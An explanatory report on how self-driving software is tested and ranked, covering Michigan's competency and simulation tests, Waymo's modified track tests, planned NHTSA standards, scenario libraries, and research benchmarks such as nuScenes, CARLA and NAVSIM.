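Each case's grade depends on how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision. In a simplified version, a car closing at v metres per second on a vehicle d metres ahead must decelerate by at least v² / 2d metres per second squared. The table gives this rate for a vehicle that cuts in while travelling 5 metres per second (18 km/h) slower than the tested car.

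| Gap | Braking needed (m/s²) | Range for this level (m/s²) | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.1 | Up to 0.27 | Trivial |
| 10 m | 1.3 | 0.27 to 1.96 | Low |
| 4 m | 3.1 | 1.96 to 4.41 | Medium |
| 2 m | 6.3 | 4.41 to 7.06 | High |
| 1.5 m | 8.3 | Above 7.06 | Infeasible |

The boundaries between trivial, high-risk and infeasible cases come mostly from human driving. A high-risk case requires harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used, and 7.06 m/s² is roughly the hardest braking that tyres allow on a dry road. The test leaves out trivial cases, which are too easy to be informative, and infeasible ones, in which no car could avoid a crash.

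Testers cannot run every possible cut-in, so they assume that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. A pass on a harder case counts as evidence for fewer similar cases, so the testers place hard cases closer together. They add cases until a formula gives 95% confidence that the car has the skill. But for the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure close to a passed case at zero, so the 95% figure is only as reliable as the assumption that similar cases have similar results.

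On a real track, robots stand in for other road users. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration at Mcity with a Tesla Model 3 running FSD version 12.5.5. A dummy car and a dummy child each rode on a motorised platform low enough for a real car to drive over. The testers measured the speed FSD chose on the empty road, 20 mph, and generated test cases for that speed. They then fitted the Tesla with a precise GPS receiver so that the platforms could adjust their movements and start each case at the right distance and speed. The Tesla received no signals from the test equipment and relied on its own sensors.

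To pass, a car must not hit anything. The full procedure runs each case three times because the same software can behave differently each time. One collision fails the case, regardless of who had the right of way. One failed case fails the skill, and one failed skill fails the whole test. The testers also grade how cautiously the car behaved, on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative, but those grades don't affect the result.

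### Six passes out of 14

In the published trial, only Autoware.Universe, free driving software that many researchers use, took all 14 parts, and it did so in simulation. The researchers bypassed its perception software and gave it the exact position of every other road user, so the trial tested its decisions but not its perception.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
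| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Follow a vehicle | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a stopped vehicle partly in the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% | Fail |
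| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 7% | Fail |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 56% | Fail |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |

Autoware crashed in 511 of 2,349 runs. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it hit most of those who stepped into the road elsewhere, even though it was driving at only 18 km/h. In those runs it took up to 3.1 seconds to begin braking, compared with at most 1.5 seconds at the crosswalk, and then often braked too gently. Autoware never steered away in the 153 runs in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane. It avoided a collision in 44 of them, but 24 of those 44 ended before the two cars had met.

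Some failures reflect the scoring as much as the software. In 63 of the 165 collisions with left-turning vehicles, the other driver began the turn when Autoware was at most 1.3 metres from where their paths crossed. Stopping within 1.3 metres from 18 km/h would take almost 10 m/s² of braking, which exceeds the researchers' own limit. Autoware could perhaps have avoided the collision by speeding up, but few driving examiners would fail a learner for such a crash.

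Some of Autoware's passes also involved questionable driving that a test counting only collisions would not detect. It stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind other cars, more than twice the upper end of the range the researchers consider normal. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, it drove past in a third of the runs, once leaving a gap of 24 centimetres.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's, so the trial shows that the test can expose dangerous decisions, but not how the industry would score. The Tesla passed all ten of its cases, five with a left-turning car and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk. These were two of Autoware's weakest skills, but the results can't be used to rank the two systems, because the Tesla faced fewer cases, drove on a real track at a different speed, and had to detect the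 dummies itself. It was also running driver assistance, not a driverless system.

### Waymo and the hidden pedestrian

Waymo ran into a different problem when it put its driverless car through tests designed for simpler systems. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, a conference paper by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describes the tests. They picked some of the hardest procedures from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, and from NHTSA's draft tests for driver assistance.

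In one Euro NCAP test, a child-sized dummy runs into the road from behind two parked cars, and the approaching car has to brake in time. The dummy needs a run-up to reach the required speed, so it starts to one side of the parked cars. Waymo's sensors detected it there before it disappeared behind the parked cars. The Waymo car tracked the dummy and slowed down early, so the emergency never happened. In a similar test with a cyclist, the sensors detected the dummy over, between and underneath the parked cars.

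The testers then made the car's task harder. They parked two more vehicles beside the originals and put objects underneath them to block the view. The car was also slowing for a junction ahead, so they deleted the side road and its stop sign from the car's map and covered the signs on the track. For another test, they put a taller vehicle in front to block the car's view over it. They also shortened the distance at which another car cut in, from 7.5 metres to as little as 3 metres. The Waymo car did not touch anything in any of the original or modified tests.

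A careful driver slows down for a child who might run out, which greatly shortens the distance needed to stop. With braking of 7 m/s², and leaving aside reaction time, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 5 metres from 30 km/h. A test of how safely the car drives should give it credit for slowing down. But Euro NCAP wanted to measure emergency braking, which the original run didn't measure. If Waymo had reported that run as a pass, readers might have concluded that the car could stop for a child it had not seen coming. Schnelle and colleagues warn that passes in unmodified tests could create false confidence.

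The paper calls some of the slowing "spurious", because the car sometimes braked when it could not tell whether the vehicles at the roadside were parked or waiting in a traffic lane. A car that crawled past every parked vehicle would do well in this test, even though it would be a nuisance in a city.

Testers can recreate the emergency by changing the layout until the car no longer detects the child early, but then developers would face different tests. Waymo's car would face four parked cars, while a rival with weaker sensors would face two. It would be fairer to test every developer's car in the same two versions. In one, the standard parked cars would stay in place and testers would record how fast the car was going when the child appeared. In the other, a solid wall would hide the child from every kind of sensor. The paper mentions a temporary wall as a possible obstruction, and with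 one, testers wouldn't have to adapt the layout to each car.

### Whether every developer would face the same test

Peng points out that when a published test fixes every speed and distance in advance, engineers can tune a car to those values without making it safer at others. The proposed solution is to publish the range of each value and draw the test cases at random from within those ranges. Every car would get the same number of cases at each level of difficulty, so that no car had an easier test.

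Random values prevent developers from memorising the test, but the testers still need to know which cases are hard. Autoware's results suggest that braking effort is an unreliable guide to difficulty. With pedestrians away from a crosswalk, it crashed in 73% of high-risk runs and 78% of low-risk ones. Two cars could be given tests that the testers rate as equally difficult and still face very different numbers of cases that expose their weaknesses. Random values also don't stop a company from concentrating on the 14 published skills and neglecting the rest. Still, a developer that trained its car to stop for a child at any realistic speed and distance would have made it safer, even if it did so only to pass the test.

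Ranking is harder still when cars have different operating domains. Passing all 16 of its scenarios doesn't show that a shuttle drives better than a robotaxi that passes 33 of 35. Testing each car only on the skills it needs makes sense for a licence, just as a motorcyclist doesn't have to reverse a truck to get one. To compare two developers, an evaluator would have to use only the skills that both domains require and report the others separately.

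Many driverless cars also depend on detailed maps, and no track comes with one in every company's format. Schnelle and colleagues warn that a special map could distort the result, even if nobody intends to cheat. In their own tests, removing a junction from the map changed the car's speed. A car may also drive differently on a track because it has no earlier trips there from which to learn where pedestrians usually cross. That history is hard to replace, but an independent tester could reduce the map problem by giving every company the same survey of the track and freezing each company's map before drawing the test cases. DARPA did something similar in 2007.

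The main statistical weakness of a track test is its small number of runs. The arithmetic is the same as for crash-free miles. A car that fails one case in four would still pass ten independent cases in a row about 6% of the time, so the Tesla's ten passes cannot rule out a failure rate that high. Repeating the same case three times can also miss a fault. Autoware hit a right-turning vehicle in only one of three nearly identical runs, when it did not brake at all. If a car fails a case one time in three, there is about a 70% chance of seeing a failure in three runs. If it fails one time in 20, that chance drops to 14%, and the tester would need 59 runs to raise it to 95%.

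Testers would also have to account for software updates. They could repeat a small random sample of cases after each major update, though a small sample would miss rare faults.

Cars that pass on the track may still fail on the road, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Waymo's car passed every test in the paper. Yet Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the company later recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Neither situation is among Michigan's 14 skills. Testers could add both, but only after cars had already failed at them on public roads.

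Track equipment also limits the tests. The platform that carried the dummy car in Waymo's tests could not repeatedly brake harder than about half the acceleration of gravity without damaging its wheels. Schnelle and colleagues calculated that none of their car-to-car tests, even the modified ones, had a high probability of causing a severe injury if the tested car did not react. Waymo prefers simulation and road driving, which cover more situations, but the company largely runs these itself.

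Supporters of a track test can reply that ordinary situations matter more than unusual ones. Liu and colleagues cite research finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They also don't claim that a pass proves a car safe. A pass shows only that the car avoids some well-known mistakes, but a car that hits a pedestrian in 79% of runs is plainly unfit for city streets.

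### The planned federal test

NHTSA now intends to write a competency test into federal law through a project called ADS Performance Assessment, which began in March 2026 and which it expects to end in one or more federal safety standards. The government's regulatory agenda of July 2026 gives the fullest description. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda*, the agency will ask the public how to assess driverless vehicles, then identify behavioural competencies and tests for them that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The tests should take account of how a company plans to operate its cars and where they would drive themselves. NHTSA also wants measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency.

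That last aim could address the complaint that cars pass tests and then fail in traffic. If fleets that did well at yielding to pedestrians also hit fewer of them per mile, the test would have proved useful. But NHTSA would need the mileage data it has declined to collect to check this.

The requirement that tests be objective is hard to reconcile with random tests. In a Bloomberg interview republished by Claims Journal, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said that a manufacturer must be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A standard could still specify a range of speeds and distances and require the car to pass at any point within it, as NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking does. Software that behaves differently from one run to the next is a bigger difficulty. A manufacturer might certify a car after it passes a test twice, and the car might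 then hit the dummy when NHTSA's inspectors run the test a third time. If the standard allowed for such failures, NHTSA would be accepting in writing that a certified car may sometimes hit the dummy.

On September 3, 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles that runs to 2030. Its press release, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", but the strategy is not binding. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that NHTSA was still developing an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to ask for ideas before it drafts a rule. Fischer calls the work a possible first step towards mandatory certification.

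Morrison aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. By then NHTSA would have to publish the advance notice, study the comments, propose a rule, take comments again and issue the final version. Sidley doubts NHTSA will manage this, and notes that a proposal to require automatic braking on heavy trucks, a much simpler technology to test, has been pending for three years.

Even a finished standard might not produce a ranking. Under self-certification, each manufacturer would run the tests itself. Unless NHTSA also required companies to publish their results, the public could not tell a car that barely passed from one that passed by a wide margin.

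## Simulated traffic and shared scenario libraries

Computer simulation avoids one of the main limits of track tests, the small number of runs. Testers can put software through thousands of dangerous situations overnight without hurting anyone, and repeat them all after every update. Developers already simulate driving, but mostly with their own tools and choice of situations. Several governments have funded common libraries of test situations to replace these. Liu and colleagues, the Michigan team behind the Behavioral Competency Test, go further and use simulated traffic to estimate a car's crash rate per mile.

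### From a recording to a test

A scenario describes a short traffic situation, including the road, the weather and what each car, cyclist or pedestrian does. In the interview *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained* (James, 2023), Siddartha Khastgir, who runs testing research at the University of Warwick, describes two ways to produce scenarios. Researchers can search crash records, insurance claims and road recordings for patterns that lead to collisions. They can also study a system's design, work out how it might fail, and write a scenario to provoke that failure.

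They then put the scenario into a standard format. ASAM, an industry standards body, publishes OpenDRIVE for describing roads and OpenSCENARIO for describing what road users do. Any simulator that supports both can recreate the situation to test another company's car.

A scenario usually contains ranges instead of fixed values. For example, a cut-in with ten possible gaps, ten speed differences and five sideways speeds gives 500 tests, and four kinds of weather raise that to 2,000. Nobody can run every combination of a long list, so Khastgir's group uses algorithms that search for the values most likely to cause a failure. In each run, the software being tested controls its own car and can brake or swerve.

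A shared format does not guarantee comparable results. ASAM (2021) warns that results from different suppliers' simulation tools may not be comparable. For example, if one simulator lets a car brake at 8 metres per second squared and another at 7, a car travelling at 50 km/h will stop in about 12 metres in the first but take about 14 in the second, where it would hit a pedestrian 13 metres away.

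### Who runs the libraries

PEGASUS was a German project, funded by the federal economics ministry, that ran from January 2016 to June 2019. *PEGASUS*, a page from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), lists Audi and Opel among the participants. The project developed its methods on a Level 3 motorway system. At Level 3, the driver need not watch the road but must take over when asked, according to BASt, Germany's highway research institute. The partners collected recorded traffic in a database, extracted scenarios from it, ran them in simulation and checked some of the results on a track. The process ended with a recommendation on whether to release the system, according to elektroniknet's *Project Pegasus*.

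Safety Pool, which the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI launched in 2021, is open to far more organisations. By early 2023 it held more than 250,000 scenarios, and over 500 organisations had enrolled. Members can use a public section freely, but to use the rest they need credits, which they can't buy and must earn by contributing scenarios. The managers score each contribution for originality and validity. The credit system gives developers a reason to share the hazards they discover, though they can still keep their most valuable scenarios to themselves. A contributed scenario also doesn't show how well the contributor's own car handled it.

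ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, sets out a method for evaluating safety with scenarios on motorways and similar roads, but it is not a scenario library. Liu and colleagues group it with standards for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system can't cope with the situation.

More recent European work has focused on linking existing libraries. The EU's SUNRISE project, which was due to end in August 2025, built an online platform that gives users access to several outside databases, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Its successor, SYNERGIES, has €18.6 million to connect Safety Pool with French and Dutch databases, among others. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* describes the current databases as fragmented and unable to work together.

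The public accounts of these projects include no scores for named developers. Khastgir says there can be no "golden set" of scenarios for every system, because each needs different tests for its own operating domain and design. This makes a common score hard to produce, though less so for two taxi companies on the same streets, which could run the same few thousand scenarios. Khastgir also says that companies should not compete on safety, and the people running a library that depends on companies' contributions have little reason to rank them.

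A public ranking would also need scenarios that developers had not already practiced on. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has proposed that the UN forum for vehicle rules consider an independent database under regulators' direct oversight. Its representative said companies were building their own databases for research and product development.

Even a fair score on a good library would not be a crash rate, because a library does not show how often each situation occurs. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented taxi companies, each fail one scenario in 1,000. Alder's cars hit a vehicle that cuts in at a particular angle, which happens once every 5,000 miles. Birch's cars fail in a situation that occurs once every 5 million miles. Their scores are identical, but Alder's failure will cause crashes 1,000 times as often as Birch's. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, give this as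 the reason to simulate whole traffic environments.

### Building a town full of fallible drivers

The Driving Intelligence Test runs on TeraSim, a free traffic simulator that the Michigan team developed. The tested software drives laps of a virtual copy of Mcity, which has six signalled intersections, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot main road. A lap ends when the car completes the route or crashes. The simulator places the other vehicles at random each time, so a developer cannot tune its car to a fixed sequence of events.

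Standard traffic models don't produce realistic crashes, because their designers assumed that drivers always keep a safe distance. The researchers therefore made the simulated drivers inattentive. At each time step, every driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. For example, a driver who overlooks an oncoming car may turn left in front of it.

The researchers then adjusted these chances over repeated runs until the simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones, and in similar ways. The final version produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

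### Making danger common and weighting it back

If crashes happen three times per million miles, a computer would spend nearly all its time simulating uneventful driving. The test avoids this with importance sampling, a statistical technique that makes rare events more frequent and then gives each one less weight in the results.

Let P(x) be the probability of a particular lap x in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the more dangerous traffic of the test. The lap's weight is:

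W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

After n laps, the estimated chance of a crash per lap is:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × [W(x₁)C(x₁) + W(x₂)C(x₂) + … + W(xₙ)C(xₙ)]

Here C is 1 if a lap ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the average distance driven per lap gives a rate per mile.

In a simplified case, testers make one dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times more frequent. The car then has 5 crashes in 10,000 simulated miles, all caused by that manoeuvre. Each crash has a weight of 0.001, so the estimated rate is:

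5 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.0000005 crashes per mile

That is 5 crashes in 10 million miles. Without the weights, the same run would give an estimate of 5,000. The test took 9,990,000 fewer miles of simulation, but the estimate still depends on only five crashes, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 12 in 10 million miles.

In the full test, a lap's weight is the product of the ratios from all its time steps. If a crash requires two manoeuvres in succession, and the test makes each one 1,000 times more frequent, that crash counts as a millionth of a crash.

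The program also has to decide which manoeuvres to make more frequent. At each step, it multiplies the probability of each action a nearby vehicle might take by the chance that the action would cause a collision with the tested car. It then makes dangerous actions more likely for the vehicle with the highest total, while the others drive normally. In the first version of their paper, from May 2025, Liu and colleagues explain that they multiply the probabilities of these dangerous actions by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. An error with a natural chance of 1 in 100,000 therefore rises to 3% at an intersection, but only to 1% elsewhere.

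Sun and colleagues estimate that the required mileage falls by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If that held for commercial systems, each company would need at most 228,000 simulated miles, instead of the 228 million miles in the earlier comparison.

### One crash every 332 miles

The published results cover only Autoware.Universe, which failed eight of the 14 skills in the Behavioral Competency Test. Liu and colleagues estimate that it would have 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for an average human driver.

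The simulation ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on several cloud computers. The paper's text gives neither the total simulated distance nor a confidence interval. Readers can't calculate the interval without the number of crashes and the weight of each.

An earlier estimate for the same software gives some idea of how much the figures can move.

| | Sun and colleagues (March 2025) | Liu and colleagues (May 2025 and October 2026) |
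|---|---|---|
| Laps | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware's crashes per 1,000 miles | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Autoware's rate relative to humans | 2,200 times | 1,000 times |

The ratio fell by more than half, more because the human baseline changed than because Autoware's rate did. The computing times are identical, so both estimates may come from the same runs, with different laps included. In the May 2025 version, the researchers explain that they excluded laps in which the simulation or the software behaved abnormally, such as when the car got stuck. Excluding these laps is reasonable for a crash rate, but a car that gets stuck in a roundabout has still failed at driving, and California now requires companies to report such stops by driverless cars.

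The human baseline also has familiar problems. The figure of 1.86 matches the national rate of crashes, not the rate of crashed vehicles, which is 3.3. Using 3.3 would reduce the first ratio from 2,200 to about 1,260. The simulation also records impacts at under 5 mph, many of which human drivers would never report. These problems could not explain a thousandfold gap, so the conclusion that Autoware drove far worse than people in this simulation holds. But they could reverse the result for a commercial system that crashes about as often as people do.

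### What the laps uncovered

The test also revealed specific faults, which may be its most useful result so far. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes changed its path to avoid a car that was edging in, then stopped and could not continue. The fault appeared only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. The researchers reported it to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

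Autoware also relied too much on its right of way. It did not slow down for aggressive drivers entering a roundabout until they were already in its path, which led to several crashes. At an intersection, it stopped halfway through a left turn on a green light because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and predicted that a car facing a red light would drive through. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation.

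Sun and colleagues describe a crash that required two drivers to make mistakes, one after the other. A car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a stop. After that car had left, Autoware pulled away so slowly that an inattentive driver hit it from behind. Autoware would have passed a test that ended when the first danger was over.

### When one crash outweighs the rest

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but the result of a single test can be far off if the program wrongly estimates which situations are dangerous. The program bases its estimates on a model of a human driver because it has no information about how the tested software works. Software that stops where a person would keep going may crash in situations that the program rated as safe and did not make more frequent.

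In the simplified case above, suppose the car also has one crash in a situation of this kind. That crash has a weight of about 1, as much as 1,000 of the others. The estimate jumps from 0.5 crashes per million miles to about 100:

(5 × 0.001 + 1) / 10,000 = 0.0001005 crashes per mile

If such crashes really happen once every 100,000 miles, the true total is 10.5 crashes per million miles. About nine tests in ten would include none of them and give an estimate of roughly 0.5, while most of the rest would give about 100. The average over many tests would be correct, but hardly any individual test would be close. A company whose test included no unexpected crash could look 20 times safer than it is.

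Limiting how far the probabilities can rise reduces some of the imbalance between locations but doesn't solve this problem. Evaluators could publish the weights, show how much of the estimate comes from the few largest, and repeat the whole test several times. If one crash accounted for half of the estimate, readers would know not to rely on the ranking.

### Missing sensors and simplified people

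As in the competency test, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software, so the result cannot show whether the software would detect a cyclist in the rain.

This omission could reverse a comparison between developers. Suppose Alder's cars have 1.0 crashes per million miles because of bad decisions and 0.2 because their sensors miss something, while Birch's cars have 0.8 because of bad decisions and 1.0 because of their sensors. A simulation with perfect perception would rank Birch first, although its cars would crash more often on the road, at 1.8 crashes per million miles compared with 1.2 for Alder's.

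Testers could feed the software artificial camera and laser images instead. They would have to do this for systems that turn images directly into driving commands, such as those of the British company Wayve, because these may have no separate perception stage to bypass. But artificial images can be too clean or confuse the software in ways that real ones would not. University of Warwick researchers, whose partners include Wayve, are developing ways to measure how faithful such images are. They note that no standard measure exists, and that most current approaches measure how realistic an image looks rather than whether the software responds to it as it would to a real one.

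The simulated drivers are also simpler than real ones. Liu and colleagues cite research attributing 41% of crashes to failures to notice something and 33% to bad decisions, with smaller shares for poor control and sleep. In their simulation, dangerous events arise only when a driver overlooks another road user. That may produce the right number of left-turn crashes without reproducing how a drunk or impatient driver behaves just before one. Real people may also treat a robotaxi differently from other cars, for instance by pushing in front of it because they expect it to yield.

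### Getting developers to plug in

Testing a self-driving car in simulation requires access to its driving software, whereas a track test requires only the car. At each step, the simulator sends the software information about the simulated car's surroundings, and the software sends back steering, throttle and brake commands. Outside testers don't have to read the code, but the developer must build the connection and agree to let them use it. The researchers could test Autoware because anyone can download it.

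TeraSim can exchange these messages over the internet, so a company could protect its secrets by keeping its software on its own computers. But the evaluator would have to confirm that the company had connected the same version that drives its cars, because a cautious version made for the test would get a better score. An auditor could check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested software with one from a car in service.

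Mcity offers a compromise in which a real car drives on an empty track among virtual traffic. In one test, a virtual car ran a red light, and a Lincoln running Autoware braked but "collided" with it. The method captures real braking and steering, but a company would still have to let the testers insert virtual vehicles into its car's camera images or its list of detected objects.

### Do simulated crash rates hold on real roads?

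The main evidence that the simulation is realistic is the close match between 2.93 and 3.00 human crashes per million miles. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted the drivers' error rates to fit Michigan's crash records and then compared the results with the same records, so the match shows that the adjustment worked. A stronger test would be to fit the model to one city and see whether it predicts the crash rate in another. Liu and colleagues also show that their simulated traffic varies in density, speed and waiting time, but they had no real data to compare these with.

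The track demonstration adds a little support. The Lincoln crashed in various ways over several laps, which the researchers describe as consistent with the simulation, but they report no crash rate from the track, and the surrounding traffic was still virtual. They consider the gap between simulation and reality one of the biggest challenges for this test, and name both sensor data and human behaviour as causes.

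None of this evidence compares an automated system's simulated crash rate with its rate on real streets. Waymo would be the obvious candidate for such a study because it has driven enough public miles to give a reliable crash rate. Researchers would need to simulate the streets where it operates, run the software version that drove there in the simulation, and publish their prediction before looking at the crash records. If they did the same for a second company and correctly predicted which of the two crashed more often, that would be direct evidence that a simulated ranking can be trusted.

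## Research benchmarks for driving software

University researchers already rank driving software using benchmarks, which test every program on the same driving tasks and score it by a fixed rule. They publish the results in papers or on online leaderboards. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle because nearly all the programs are research models that anyone can download. But researchers have found it hard to write a scoring rule that reliably rewards good driving.

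Benchmarks differ most in whether the software's decisions affect what it sees next. In open-loop evaluation, the software receives a recording from a real car and plans a path for the next few seconds. The evaluator scores the plan without carrying it out. In closed-loop evaluation, the software drives a simulated car, so if it drifts half a metre to the left, its next camera image shows the road from there. Open-loop tests are cheap and use real images, but they can't show whether the software recovers from its own mistakes.

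### Planning without looking

nuScenes is a collection of recorded drives that its creators published to test how well software recognises objects. Around 2022, researchers began using it to compare planners, the programs that choose a car's path. They measured how far each planned path strayed from the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. According to *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, a guide for researchers and reviewers, the nuScenes team had deliberately not proposed such a test.

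Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a planner that used no camera or laser data, only information about the car's own motion, such as its speed and recent path. Its average error was still about 20% lower than that of planners with cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, then removed the recent path, because a human had driven it, and compared the resulting planner, Ego-MLP, with two well-known camera-based models, UniAD and VAD.

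| Planner | Average path error | Plans that hit something | Plans that cross a curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and motion data | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and motion data | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |

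Ego-MLP roughly matched the best camera-based planners on path error and collisions without using any images of the road. When Li and colleagues gave blank images to VAD, a camera-based planner, it could no longer detect anything, but its plans were nearly as good as before. When they set its speed input to 100 metres per second, the plans became wildly impractical.

The car was driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and a planner can usually match the human driver there by holding its speed and direction. The recorded motion also reflects some of the human's decisions. A driver who has noticed a red light is already braking, so a planner that continues braking will stop in about the right place. Researchers also derived the planner's turn command from the path the human was about to take.

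Path error is also a poor measure of safety. The plans from a camera-only version of UniAD strayed almost three times as far from the human driver's path as Ego-MLP's did, but they crossed the curb less often. A planner that waits behind a parked van when the human drove around it gets a large error, even if both choices are safe.

Some researchers still defend open-loop testing. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are valuable because they are fast, and that the real problem is the choice of test data and measures. *Common Mistakes* agrees that better open-loop measures are possible, but asks reviewers to reject any paper whose claims rest only on nuScenes planning results.

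### Driving scores in CARLA

CARLA is a free driving simulator built on a video-game engine. Teams submit software to the CARLA Leaderboard, which runs it on secret routes with merging traffic, roundabouts, pedestrians and emergency vehicles. A route's driving score is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor, and the final score is the average over all routes.

In version 2.0, each infraction multiplies the factor by a set number, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. The number is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one pedestrian and runs one red light scores:

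80 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 28

Version 2.1 replaced this rule in March 2025. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives each infraction a weight, such as 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.40 for a red light, and divides the completed percentage by one plus the total. The same drive now scores:

80 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.40) = 33.3

CARLA changed the rule because teams had found that they could score higher by stopping early. The table shows why stopping early raised scores, with the example of a car that hits another vehicle in each fifth of the route.

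| Route completed | Collisions | Score in version 2.0 | Score in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This car scored highest under the old rule by parking after 40% of the route, but under the new rule it scores higher by continuing, even though its collisions rise from two to five. The change suits a contest meant to produce software that finishes its routes, but a safety regulator would not give the run with more collisions the higher score.

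CARLA's long routes make it hard to tell which situation caused a low score. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built Bench2Drive on the same simulator, with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation. It keeps the older scoring method, in which penalties are multiplied together, and also reports the share of routes completed without an infraction. The model in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) has a driving score of 89 and completes 70% of the routes without an infraction, compared with 46 and 16% for UniAD.

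*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores on Bench2Drive partly measure the benchmark's own steering. Most models output a path, which Bench2Drive's standard controller converts into steering. The controller can aim at a point on the model's path or at the next point on the prescribed route. It uses the route point whenever that requires a smaller steering angle or the two differ too much. In some situations, this happens more than half the time.

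The researchers, who worked at BMW and two universities, switched off this correction on a standard set of ten routes. UniAD's score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. They also tested a dummy program that ignored its cameras and steered towards the route points at a constant 18 km/h. It scored 49 with the standard controller. Ten routes are too few for a difference of a few points to mean much, but UniAD's 33-point drop is far larger than that.

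Bench2Drive's comfort score rewards cars for standing still. It divides each drive into one-second segments and counts those without abrupt movements, so a stuck car gains a comfortable segment every second. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

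nuPlan, another closed-loop benchmark, starts from about 300 hours of real driving in four cities. Each test lasts 15 seconds, and the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or react to the tested car. The planner receives a map with everyone's position already marked, so nuPlan, like the Autoware trials at Michigan, tests decisions and not perception.

### Four seconds of real traffic

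NAVSIM tries to combine real camera images with some of the consequences of driving. The software sees a recorded scene once and plans four seconds ahead. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan while the other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The benchmark's paper, *NAVSIM* (2024), defines the score for each scene as:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

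NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it is at fault for hitting a road user. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the safe maximum estimated by a rule-based planner with perfect information. TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.92. The same plan would score 0.50 if it included a near miss and 0 if it included an at-fault crash into another car.

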